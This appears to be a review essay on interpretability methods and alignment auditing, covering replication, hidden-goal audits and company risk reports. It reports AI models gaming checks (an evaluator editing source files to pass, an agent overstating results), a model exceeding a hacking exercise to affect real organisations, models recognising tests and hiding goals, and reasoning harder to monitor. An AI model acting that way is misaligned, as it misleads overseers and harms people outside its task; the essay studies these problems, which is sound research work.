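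Of the 185 scored claims, 53.5% had a gap. The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two rungs for 23. Gaps were as common in the body of a paper as in the abstract, so lack of space doesn't explain them. The average rate of gaps was 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in papers on practical applications.

Seven AI models then rated the same claims independently, finding gaps in 34.4% to 65.6% of them. One of the seven was Claude Opus 4.5 again, which found gaps in only 41.9% this time, using a fixed prompt. All seven agreed on whether a gap existed for just under half of the claims. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to Cohen's kappa, but for two or more raters), was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording. The team had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance.

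Human checking was limited. People defined the rungs and reviewed the worked examples that guided the models. In a fact check of 43 claims against the original papers, 84% needed no correction, and most errors concerned where in the paper a claim appeared. Joshi and colleagues also mention human judgements of about 25 claims but give no figure for how often people and models agreed.

Some of the scoring rules raise the rate. "May encode" counts the same as "encodes", and "the circuit" counts as a claim that no other circuit exists, even if the authors only meant the one they had found. When Joshi and colleagues excused the 12 claims whose gap rested solely on such rules, the rate fell to 47.0%. The paper also treats "encodes" inconsistently. The audit puts it on the top rung, but the paper's checklist for authors puts "X encodes Y" on the bottom one, so an author who followed the checklist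 could receive the largest possible gap.

The audit is good evidence that researchers use causal words loosely, but it is not evidence that their findings are wrong, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it that way. One paper they used as a worked example had gaps of up to two rungs, yet several groups had independently replicated its findings.

Causal overreach is also a different fault from testing too few models. If a team trains probes on 20 models and concludes that all of them encode grammar, its claim has a gap of two rungs, and probing ten more models would not reduce it. A team that patches one head in GPT-2 small and reports that this changes the answer on its prompts has made a claim with no gap, though it tested only one model. The audit therefore can't measure how often authors generalise too far from one model. The checklist does cover this in its last item, which is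 for authors to state where a finding applies "and not beyond", such as English verb agreement in GPT-2 small.

### Assumptions that papers leave out

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, subtitled "Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims", looked for something missing from papers. An identification assumption is a condition that has to hold before an experiment can single out the claimed cause. They list three for activation patching:

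- The chosen components include every route by which the model does the task.
- Patching doesn't switch on a parallel route that is normally dormant.
- The score measures the behaviour that the researchers care about.

A high faithfulness score doesn't establish any of these. Lin and Liu cite 2024 work by Makelov and colleagues, who showed that patching one direction in a model's activations can change its behaviour as expected even if the behaviour doesn't normally depend on that direction.

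In Lin and Liu's first audit, one person coded ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five used a score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three more partly did so. In the second audit, two people coded 30 papers, and again none had a dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 substituted a score for the assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between the coders. Cohen's kappa was only 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it substituted a score for them.

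The figure of 0 out of 30 is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and a section on assumptions would be in the body of a paper. The smaller audit is better evidence because its coder searched the main text, but Lin and Liu had picked those ten papers deliberately.

A paper can also test an assumption without giving the test its own section. Lin and Liu criticise *Interpretability in the Wild* for not stating its assumption that the circuit includes every route. But the paper tested this assumption, reported that the circuit failed the hardest version of the test, and discovered the backup heads, which are a dormant parallel route. Lin and Liu also say the circuit has 10 heads, when it has 26, so they may not have read the paper closely.

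Their remedy comes from econometrics, where authors routinely explain why their data support a causal conclusion. Authors would say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and how they identified the cause. They would number their assumptions, test each one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. The team in the hypothetical bracket circuit example might write, "We assume that no other heads take over when we remove these six. If some do, our circuit is incomplete."

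Lin and Liu expect some people to object that such sections would become boilerplate, and they ask reviewers to distinguish real tests from empty ones. Their rule applies only to papers that use causal language, so an author could avoid it by writing that some heads "are associated with" closing brackets. That might still be an improvement, since the weaker claim would be easier to defend.

### Reviewing after publication

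Authors can apply both remedies while writing, but many problems emerge only later. It took a third paper, for example, to reconcile the two accounts of networks that combine rearrangements. Lan and colleagues (ACL 2026) therefore want review to continue on a shared public platform after publication.

Ordinary review ends with a decision, and there is no obvious place to publish later results that are too small for a paper, such as an extra control, a failed attempt to reproduce a plot or an abandoned extension. Lan and colleagues give the example of Variengien's check of the name circuit, which is a comment under a blog post. On the platform, the check and its code would appear beside the claim, and other people could continue the work.

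Users could also trace a claim back to the plots, experiments and assumptions it depends on. If someone refuted one of these, everyone following the claim would receive a warning. Over time, users would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, which anyone could challenge with new evidence.

Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an imaginary hospital model that flags possible heart attacks. Researchers use patching to find the components that make it answer "urgent". The auditors reproduce the results but notice that the researchers measured only the probability of "urgent", not how it compared with "non-urgent". Suppose patching a component raises the probability of "urgent" from 0.2 to 0.3 and that of "non-urgent" from 0.3 to 0.6, with other words losing the difference. The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio:

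before: ln(0.2 / 0.3) = −0.41

after: ln(0.3 / 0.6) = −0.69

The component seems to favour "urgent", but it actually tips the decision towards "non-urgent".

The proposal includes automated checks, and Lan and colleagues built a small demonstration. A language model reads an explanation of a circuit and judges whether it offers evidence on ten points, such as necessity and robustness. A toy explanation of the name circuit passed eight but failed on trying several random seeds and on exploring ties when removing components. The tool reads only the text, so it can detect whether authors mention a control but not whether the control was adequate.

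The item on seeds could also cause trouble if auditors took it to mean retraining the network. Elsewhere, Lan and colleagues suggest requiring authors to rerun published experiments with small changes, such as different starting weights. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude most studies of large commercial models, whatever their authors claimed.

Lan and colleagues answer several objections to standards. They say guidelines should be minimal and open to revision so that they don't stifle new methods. They answer the objection that the field is changing too fast for standards by noting that patching and steering have lasted through years of change. They also point out that accepting any method that works in practice still requires someone to define "works".

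Finding people to do the checks is a harder problem, because the platform has no users yet and checking other people's results brings little prestige. Lan and colleagues hope that public reviewing profiles and credit for partial contributions will attract people. Researchers already post useful checks on forums for no formal reward, so some would probably take part, but nobody has tested whether enough would.

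### AI agents that rerun the code

Part of this work can now be automated. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI evaluator that runs a project's code as well as reading its report, and tested it on 30 interpretability projects. AI agents had produced 20 of these, half retesting known results such as the name circuit and half exploring open questions such as how a model detects sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories from human researchers.

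The evaluator used yes-or-no checklists to assess each project's coherence (whether the conclusions match the results), reproducibility (whether the code runs and a fresh attempt gives the same numbers) and generalisability. More than 90% of projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check.

These figures overstate the projects' problems, because the evaluator ran on each project three times, one failure in any run counted, and the reproducibility checks included whether code was unnecessarily repeated. The human-written repositories passed about 79% of individual checks.

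Many failures were mundane, such as missing packages or arrays of the wrong size. Others affected the conclusions:

- An agent studying acronyms scored its circuit on the first 20 examples without saying so. On the full dataset, the circuit's correlation with the model's logits was 0.72, not 0.66.
- An agent retesting the name circuit wrote that its results "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance. It may have remembered the published conclusion from its training data.
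- A human-written repository on removing concepts from models lacked the code for two of the experiments in the paper.

Human experts used the same checklists, with one expert per project, and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and found 51 that the experts had missed. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checks, but versions that couldn't run the code agreed on only about 45%. The three experts also co-wrote the study, so independent judges might have been less favourable.

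An expert took 2.2 hours per project on average, and 3.35 hours for a human-written repository, which took the evaluator about an hour. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the source files to make a check pass. It also tended to resolve unclear cases in the project's favour.

Its test of generalisability was lenient. A finding passed if the evaluator could confirm it on at least one example in a new model, and the evaluator had up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset. If only one model in five has a mechanism and each attempt uses a randomly chosen model, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Requiring a pass in all three runs makes the test stricter only if the runs try different models. In some cases the evaluator checked only that early layers played a similar role in the new model, which the experts considered insufficient.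 Bai and colleagues acknowledge that passing doesn't guarantee that a result transfers.

### Repeating a finding from the claim alone

Rerunning a paper's code can reveal mistakes in the code, but an independent attempt is a better test of the claim. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems the central claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, but not the papers or their code. Each system had to design and run its own experiments. The team compared its system, Mechanist, with Claude Code (a general-purpose coding agent) and AI Scientist (an earlier system for automated research).

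Three human experts scored how reliably each system had worked. Mechanist received 87.2% for its use of data, 83.3% for experimental design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis, beating both rivals on all four. The scores measure the quality of the work, not the share of the 16 findings that held up. A system could score well for a result that contradicted the original paper if it explained the difference plausibly.

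AI Scientist often used up its budget dealing with missing software and unusual file layouts, then stopped after only a minimal experiment. Claude Code handled those problems better but made subtler mistakes. When one claim required a particular steering method, Claude Code used a different one, and it kept the steering strength fixed where Mechanist tuned it on separate data. If a system uses the wrong method and finds nothing, a reader could easily mistake the result for a failed replication.

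Success rates are clearer for machine learning as a whole. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to reproduce one chosen result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The agents' success rate depended heavily on what each paper's authors had released.

| What the authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
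| No code | 15% |

By comparison, Salunkhe and colleagues cite a 2019 effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without the authors' code. Failed attempts used 29% of the agents' allotted computing time on average, so the agents didn't usually fail because they ran out. Their most common error was writing a whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. All four agents were weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

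### Whether cheap replication justifies asking for more models

If an agent can run an existing test on another model in the same family in an hour, authors can no longer object that running it would take months. A paper that makes a claim about the whole Pythia family, for example, could reasonably include such a test.

Interpreting the result is harder, especially when the agent finds nothing. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the second model has the mechanism. Suppose also that the agent would find it 41% of the time if it were there, borrowing the best rate from *RECLAIM* as an illustration, and would never report it falsely. After a failed search, the chance that the mechanism is present is:

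(0.5 × 0.59) / (0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5) = 0.37

The reader learns little from the failure. If the agent would find the mechanism 90% of the time when it exists, the same failure would lower the chance that it exists to 9%.

A successful attempt to repeat a finding can also mislead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an automated system whose explanations seemed competitive with those of human experts on six published circuit tasks. But the experts' explanations could be incomplete, and the system might have memorized or guessed the published answers. An agent trained on the GPT-2 literature could likewise report name movers in a new model because they were reported in GPT-2. The paper proposes instead testing whether components can replace one another, which doesn't require an expert's answer for comparison.

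According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), agents built on stronger models usually propose sensible roles for a circuit's components, but they fail more often at testing them because they plan too few tests or their code breaks.

Mechanist, an agent that runs interpretability experiments, checks whether a finding holds with a different method, dataset or model before it stops. In one project it studied prompts saying that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. In Pythia-1B, removing one attention head cut accuracy on what the person believes from 0.86 to 0.34. Removing a different group of heads cut accuracy on the facts from 0.78 to 0.21. Mechanist found similar heads in a larger Pythia model and in OLMo, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is general across model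 families.

The label "belief heads" needs at least as much scrutiny as the small sample of two model families. These results would also fit a simpler account, in which the first head copies an answer from the prompt and the others help the model recall facts from training. Both abilities are useful to any language model, so finding the heads in ten more families would not show which account is right. A better test, which an agent could run in minutes, would be a prompt that mentions Los Angeles without saying that anyone believes the final is there.

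Shared benchmarks can help researchers judge how far to trust their tools. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, provides a common set of tasks and models for comparing methods. It ranks methods that locate circuits separately from methods that locate the variables a model computes with. Lan and colleagues recommend MIB for its standard measures and private test data, and pair it with InterpBench, a set of 86 partly synthetic transformers whose circuits are known in advance. A reviewer could use an agent's record on those 86 transformers to estimate how often it misses a circuit that exists, and would need that estimate to interpret a failed search in a second model.

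## When one particular model is the thing to be understood

A company deciding whether to release an AI model needs to understand that model. If researchers find that it hides a goal, the company has reason to hold it back, whether or not any other model does the same. This is the best argument for studying one network in depth. It fits the exception Trott makes for researchers who only want to describe an individual case, and it fits Olah and colleagues' fallback of studying the few models that matter most.

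The survey *AI Deception* (2025) calls such work alignment auditing, a structured process for finding out whether a model has hidden or deceptive objectives. Auditors can search the training data for the source of suspicious behaviour. They can also try to draw out hidden objectives, either through conversation alone (a black-box technique) or with white-box techniques such as interpretability, which use the model's weights and activations.

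Even when only one model matters, auditors have to generalise from the situations they tested to the ones the model will meet in use. Suppose 3,000 test conversations, drawn at random from ordinary use, contain no misbehaviour. The formula applied earlier to models puts the 95% upper bound on the misbehaviour rate at about 0.1%, so a model that handles 10 million conversations a day could still misbehave in 10,000 of them. The bound also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Internal evidence is attractive because it might expose a tendency that the test prompts don't trigger, or show that the model can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

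### An exercise with a planted goal

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal through fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of data. Other researchers, who did not know the goal, then tried to find it, and sparse autoencoders proved useful for extracting it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) presents the exercise as a good test of whether researchers can understand a model's internals, because the organisers knew the right answer.

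The exercise also produced black-box techniques that later auditors adopted. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. A model that has learned to conceal information as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

The organisers made this model for the exercise, so nobody needed to know whether it was safe. The exercise is useful for what it suggests about auditing methods, but testing one model gives little evidence of how often a method works.

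That gap matters even to an auditor who cares about a single model. If an audit finds a hidden goal and further experiments confirm it, the finding doesn't need support from other models. If the audit finds nothing, how reassuring that is depends on how sensitive the method is, and researchers can measure sensitivity only on other models whose hidden goals they already know.

### Why the methods need many models

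Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, using example conversations and invented documents describing it. They then used two kinds of extra training to stop the models from confessing.

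An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Choosing the opening words of the model's replies, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
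| Giving the model plain text to continue, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |

The averages hide large differences between models. Among models that learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, white-box tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. Among models trained on example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, tools that had helped elsewhere often made the agent do worse. A team that tested a tool on one document-trained model could reasonably have recommended it to auditors, but the tool would not have helped with most of the other models.

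The detection rate also depends on the behaviour. With ordinary chat, the agent detected a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. With Petri's summaries, it detected the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41.

These rates affect how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden behaviour, and that the audit method finds such behaviours with probability s and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance is:

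0.1 × (1 − s) / (0.1 × (1 − s) + 0.9)

The best tool in *AuditBench* succeeded 86.6% of the time on the document-trained models with the weaker training against confessing. Using that figure for s reduces the chance to 1.5%, while using the tool's 58% average over all 56 models reduces it only to 4.5%. A developer who validated the tool on easy models would therefore underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of three.

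Even 56 models are a narrow sample, because Sheshadri and colleagues made them all from one base model (they also released versions based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B). A more serious doubt is whether results from models with planted behaviour carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that nobody knows how well they do, and that the results can depend heavily on how the researchers trained the target. *How to train your model organism* (2026) gives one reason for doubt. Across a set of models with planted biases, the success of black-box audits had a correlation of 0.79 with how readily each model stated its bias, so a benchmark built from models that readily state their biases would make auditing look easier than it is.

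Interpretability tools have done modestly in these tests so far. One of the better ones in *AuditBench* was the activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, but a tool with no effect would do at least that well about 40% of the time. Barez and colleagues likewise report that these oracles gave auditing agents no clear gains. The agents are part of the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an agent could fail to use the right evidence even when a tool turned it up, or fail to tell it apart from noise.

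### Tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

Internal evidence has been more useful in some audits of real models. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

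Anthropic's interpretability team looked for a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested. They computed it as the difference between the activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted this vector during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

The behavioural tests had returned a reassuring 0%, and more tests of the same kind would have kept returning it. The intervention gave Anthropic a reason to distrust that result, even though the team's understanding of the model was very incomplete. They had not identified a circuit for recognising tests, and the intervention did not require one.

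The 8% should be interpreted with care, because changing activations can damage a model in ways unrelated to the concept. Nanda and colleagues describe the core difficulty as verifying that the change in behaviour comes from suppressing awareness of the test. One control would be to subtract an arbitrary vector of the same size. If that also raised the rate to 8%, the result would not be evidence that awareness of the test had affected the model's behaviour. Yavuz and Quirke used this kind of check on neurons and heads, and it requires only the original model.

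The same technique may not work on the next model. Nanda and colleagues value the Sonnet case largely because they want to suppress this kind of awareness in more capable future models, and Sonnet 4.5 was one of the best stand-ins available. Anthropic's release decision concerned Sonnet itself, but for researchers elsewhere Sonnet is a sample of one, and findings from it may not hold for other models.

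The problem came up again in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's researchers used a tool that translates activations into readable descriptions, and it picked up signs that the model recognised tests without mentioning it, which an auditor reading only the model's output would have missed.

### Explaining an incident

Studying one model in depth is at least as well justified after something has gone wrong. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally available models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

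AISI could count these runs without looking inside the model, but the count doesn't explain why the model acted as it did. A model that mistook real systems for part of the simulation needs a different remedy from one that knew they were real and carried on. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the situation drove its decision, and considers these natural questions for interpretability.

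Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one of the nine transcripts in depth, then the other eight. Those eight are the right place to look for breadth. A sceptic should ask whether the explanation of the main transcript fits the others, and whether it would hold with the safeguards on. Finding the same mechanism in Gemini would not help answer either question, and its absence there would not excuse Mythos 5.

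The weakness of such a study is that the company is explaining the misconduct of its own product. AISI published an independent report alongside Anthropic's, which addresses this weakness better than studying a second model would.

### How much weight outside evaluators gave such evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a structured case that the chance of catastrophe from misalignment in its models is low. It concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. One of its claims is that these models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned in some pervasive way that the company hasn't noticed. Anthropic supports this with four arguments:

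- Its experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely in these ones.
- Its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The particular way in which it trained these models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- Its alignment assessment of the models makes it unlikely that they have it.

The first argument generalises from old models to new ones, so every worry about whether findings transfer applies to it. The report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Only the last argument rests on examining the finished models. Interpretability can contribute there. Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6, which METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed in March, included evidence from interpretability investigations.

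In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

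An argument from limited capabilities doesn't depend on looking inside the models. Interpretability may have added something to Anthropic's assessment, but it wasn't the main reason METR agreed. The case therefore gives only modest support to the claim that detailed study of a particular model can settle whether it is safe. The criticism applies to all of the report's methods, though, and doesn't imply that interpretability is weaker than the behavioural tests.

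Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test any finding on the models. Anthropic could veto publication, though it asked for no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Their reason for agreeing also won't hold for long. As models become more capable, developers can rely less on the argument that a model couldn't do much harm, and will need better evidence about what each one is disposed to do.

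### Knowledge that expires

One objection to studying a particular model is that companies replace models quickly. AISI reported the Mythos 5 incident on August 4, 2026, and Anthropic published its assessment on October 23. By December 3, Lindsey was discussing Mythos 5.2. A circuit study that takes as long as the one on GPT-2 small might be published when hardly anyone still uses the model it describes.

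Even closely related versions can differ in ways that matter to an auditor. According to Lindsey, Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An auditor who had established that Mythos 5's written reasoning was a good guide to its behaviour would have to test this again for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI has similarly reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

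How much usefulness a study loses when its model is replaced depends on what the study was for. A finding that informs a release decision has served its purpose once the company has decided. An explanation of an incident can remain useful if it points to something in the training process, because the next model will probably go through much of the same process. Lindsey says one aim of the Anthropic team's work is to anticipate how training will shape later models. The list of which heads do what becomes outdated fastest, even though it usually takes the longest to produce.

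This kind of case study therefore has to be done quickly, whereas the Redwood team's did not. Attribution graphs and automated agents speed up the work, and a steering vector computed from two prompts speeds it up more.

### Models that outsiders can't open

Most researchers can't examine the models that matter most. They can't patch activations in Mythos 5 or repeat the steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5, so they have to take an existence claim about a closed model on trust, whereas anyone can check a result on GPT-2 small.

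Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are too high-level and imprecise to confirm or refute. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence, in enough detail that a competitor could try the same method on its own models and outside scientists could reach their own conclusions. METR's own report on an incident involving OpenAI's agents only partly met this standard, because it included an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and code.

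After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the August risk report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic has since announced that six METR staff will get access similar to an employee's. Such access would let an outside evaluator repeat an internal experiment, although everyone else would still have to trust the evaluator's account.

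Open models can partly fill the gap for methods. Sheshadri and colleagues released their 56 models along with the auditing agent, so anyone can check how well a tool finds planted behaviours. But outsiders can't check whether the tool works equally well on a closed model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises this problem for recent work on individual neurons, saying that it may well carry over to the leading companies' models, but outsiders don't know because the architectures aren't public.

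### The objection that detailed explanation is the wrong goal

Faster work or wider access would not satisfy some critics. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers should stop trying to explain models part by part and start from high-level patterns, because large models are complex systems like the weather or the mind. Meteorologists don't make forecasts by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons.

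Their strongest argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave things out. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte, a billion times less. If so short a description captured what the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. The explanation will tend to omit the unusual cases in which no simple rule applies, and many of the dangers lie in those cases.

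Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that interpretability has a poor track record, calling the returns from a decade of work "roughly nonexistent". It took months of intensive work to find the components involved in Chinchilla's multiple-choice answers, and those components explained less when the researchers slightly changed the format of the questions.

The compression argument is strong against attempts to explain a whole model, but much weaker against audits that address a narrow question. Whether a model recognises a test, for example, is a yes-or-no question that can have a short answer even if the model is complex. The track record has also improved since the argument was made in May 2025, with the Sonnet 4.5 audit as the clearest example.

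That example, however, supports Hendrycks and Hiscott on method. They recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop and which works with patterns of activity spread over many neurons. The vector that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet's activations is such a pattern. They object to the level of detail at which researchers study models, and researchers can work at any level of detail with one model or many. A reviewer persuaded by their argument therefore has no particular reason to ask for a second network.

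### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Interpretability researchers are having their own version of this argument. Some take the ambitious position that they should aim to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible. Others take the pragmatic position that they should pick a problem that matters for safety and use whatever solves it, even if they understand little of the network afterwards.

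Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had adopted a pragmatic approach. Nanda and colleagues say they had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including their own. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring how accurately these reconstructed a model's activations. They came to think that they had learned little from this measure about whether the autoencoders were useful, and that they learned more by trying them on tasks. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but these classifiers mostly didn't.

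They now ask that every project have a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that tracks progress towards the real goal. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first and setting a time limit on open-ended exploration, with two weeks as their own target.

A year spent on one circuit would clearly break that rule. But the DeepMind team counts "deep dives" into why a model behaves as it does among the things interpretability researchers do best, and considers them a natural fit for auditing. It objects to long studies that don't test along the way whether the researchers have understood anything. Such a test can be modest. A team that thinks it knows why a model deceives users could predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception, and then try it. A reviewer could ask for such a prediction instead of results on a second model.

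Proxy tasks raise another form of the generality problem, because a method can succeed on the proxy and fail at the real goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only catches a model when it writes "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a badly chosen benchmark and miss strategic deception altogether. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

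Anthropic's team stayed with the ambitious programme for longer. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that its priorities had shifted from fully understanding a network's mechanisms to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, and models had begun to misbehave in ways that needed explaining. The team now investigates the causes of particular incidents and works on monitors that read a model's activations for signs of trouble that don't appear in its text.

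These two lines of work need different evidence. An investigation of one incident is almost by definition a case study, and the change of priorities gives such studies more room. A monitor has to work on new conversations and on the next version of the model, so its builders need the broader evidence that *AuditBench* tries to supply. Lindsey says the new tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

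Some researchers still defend the ambitious position. In October 2026 Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual neurons are understandable after all. Many researchers had come to believe in superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. If so, researchers need to untangle the network with a second model before studying it. Cammarata thinks they misread the evidence, much of which came from InceptionV1, an early image network. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata finds that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

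If this is right, long studies of one network become more attractive, because researchers could work on its own parts directly and have AI agents run the experiments. It would also confirm what reviewers worry about, since much of the field would have mistaken one network's architectural faults for a fact about neural networks. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The estimate that about 90% of neurons in a language model have one main job also comes from a single open model, so the new view, like the old one, still needs to be tested on more models.

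### Where this work appears

Hardly any of the model-specific work described here went through conference peer review. The investigation of Mythos 5 and the risk report are on Anthropic's website, and METR published its review itself. The DeepMind team announced its change of direction in a forum post, and Cammarata's essay is on a Goodfire site. Barez and colleagues found enough work published in these ways that they colour the citations in their overview of the field by whether the work was formally published.

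Some interpretability work was never meant to be a paper. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic collects preliminary results, including minor points the team is unlikely to write up, and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Other work appears in journals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues, came out in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in September 2025.

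Reviewers can't block single-model studies by company teams in any strong sense, because these teams have the models, the money and an audience, and they publish when they like. Reviewers are more plausibly an obstacle for doctoral students and university groups, whose careers depend on accepted papers. But these researchers mostly work on small open models that no one is deciding whether to release, so the argument from release decisions helps them least, even though the objection to single-model studies hurts them most. A student who spends a year on Pythia-410M has to defend the project in some other way, for example by what it teaches about methods, and that gives reviewers a reason to ask for more models.

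Publishing without review also means that nobody outside the company can insist on corrections to its post before it appears, the way reviewers did with *Interpretability in the Wild*. If the post lacks an important control and the model is closed, outsiders can't run that control afterwards either.
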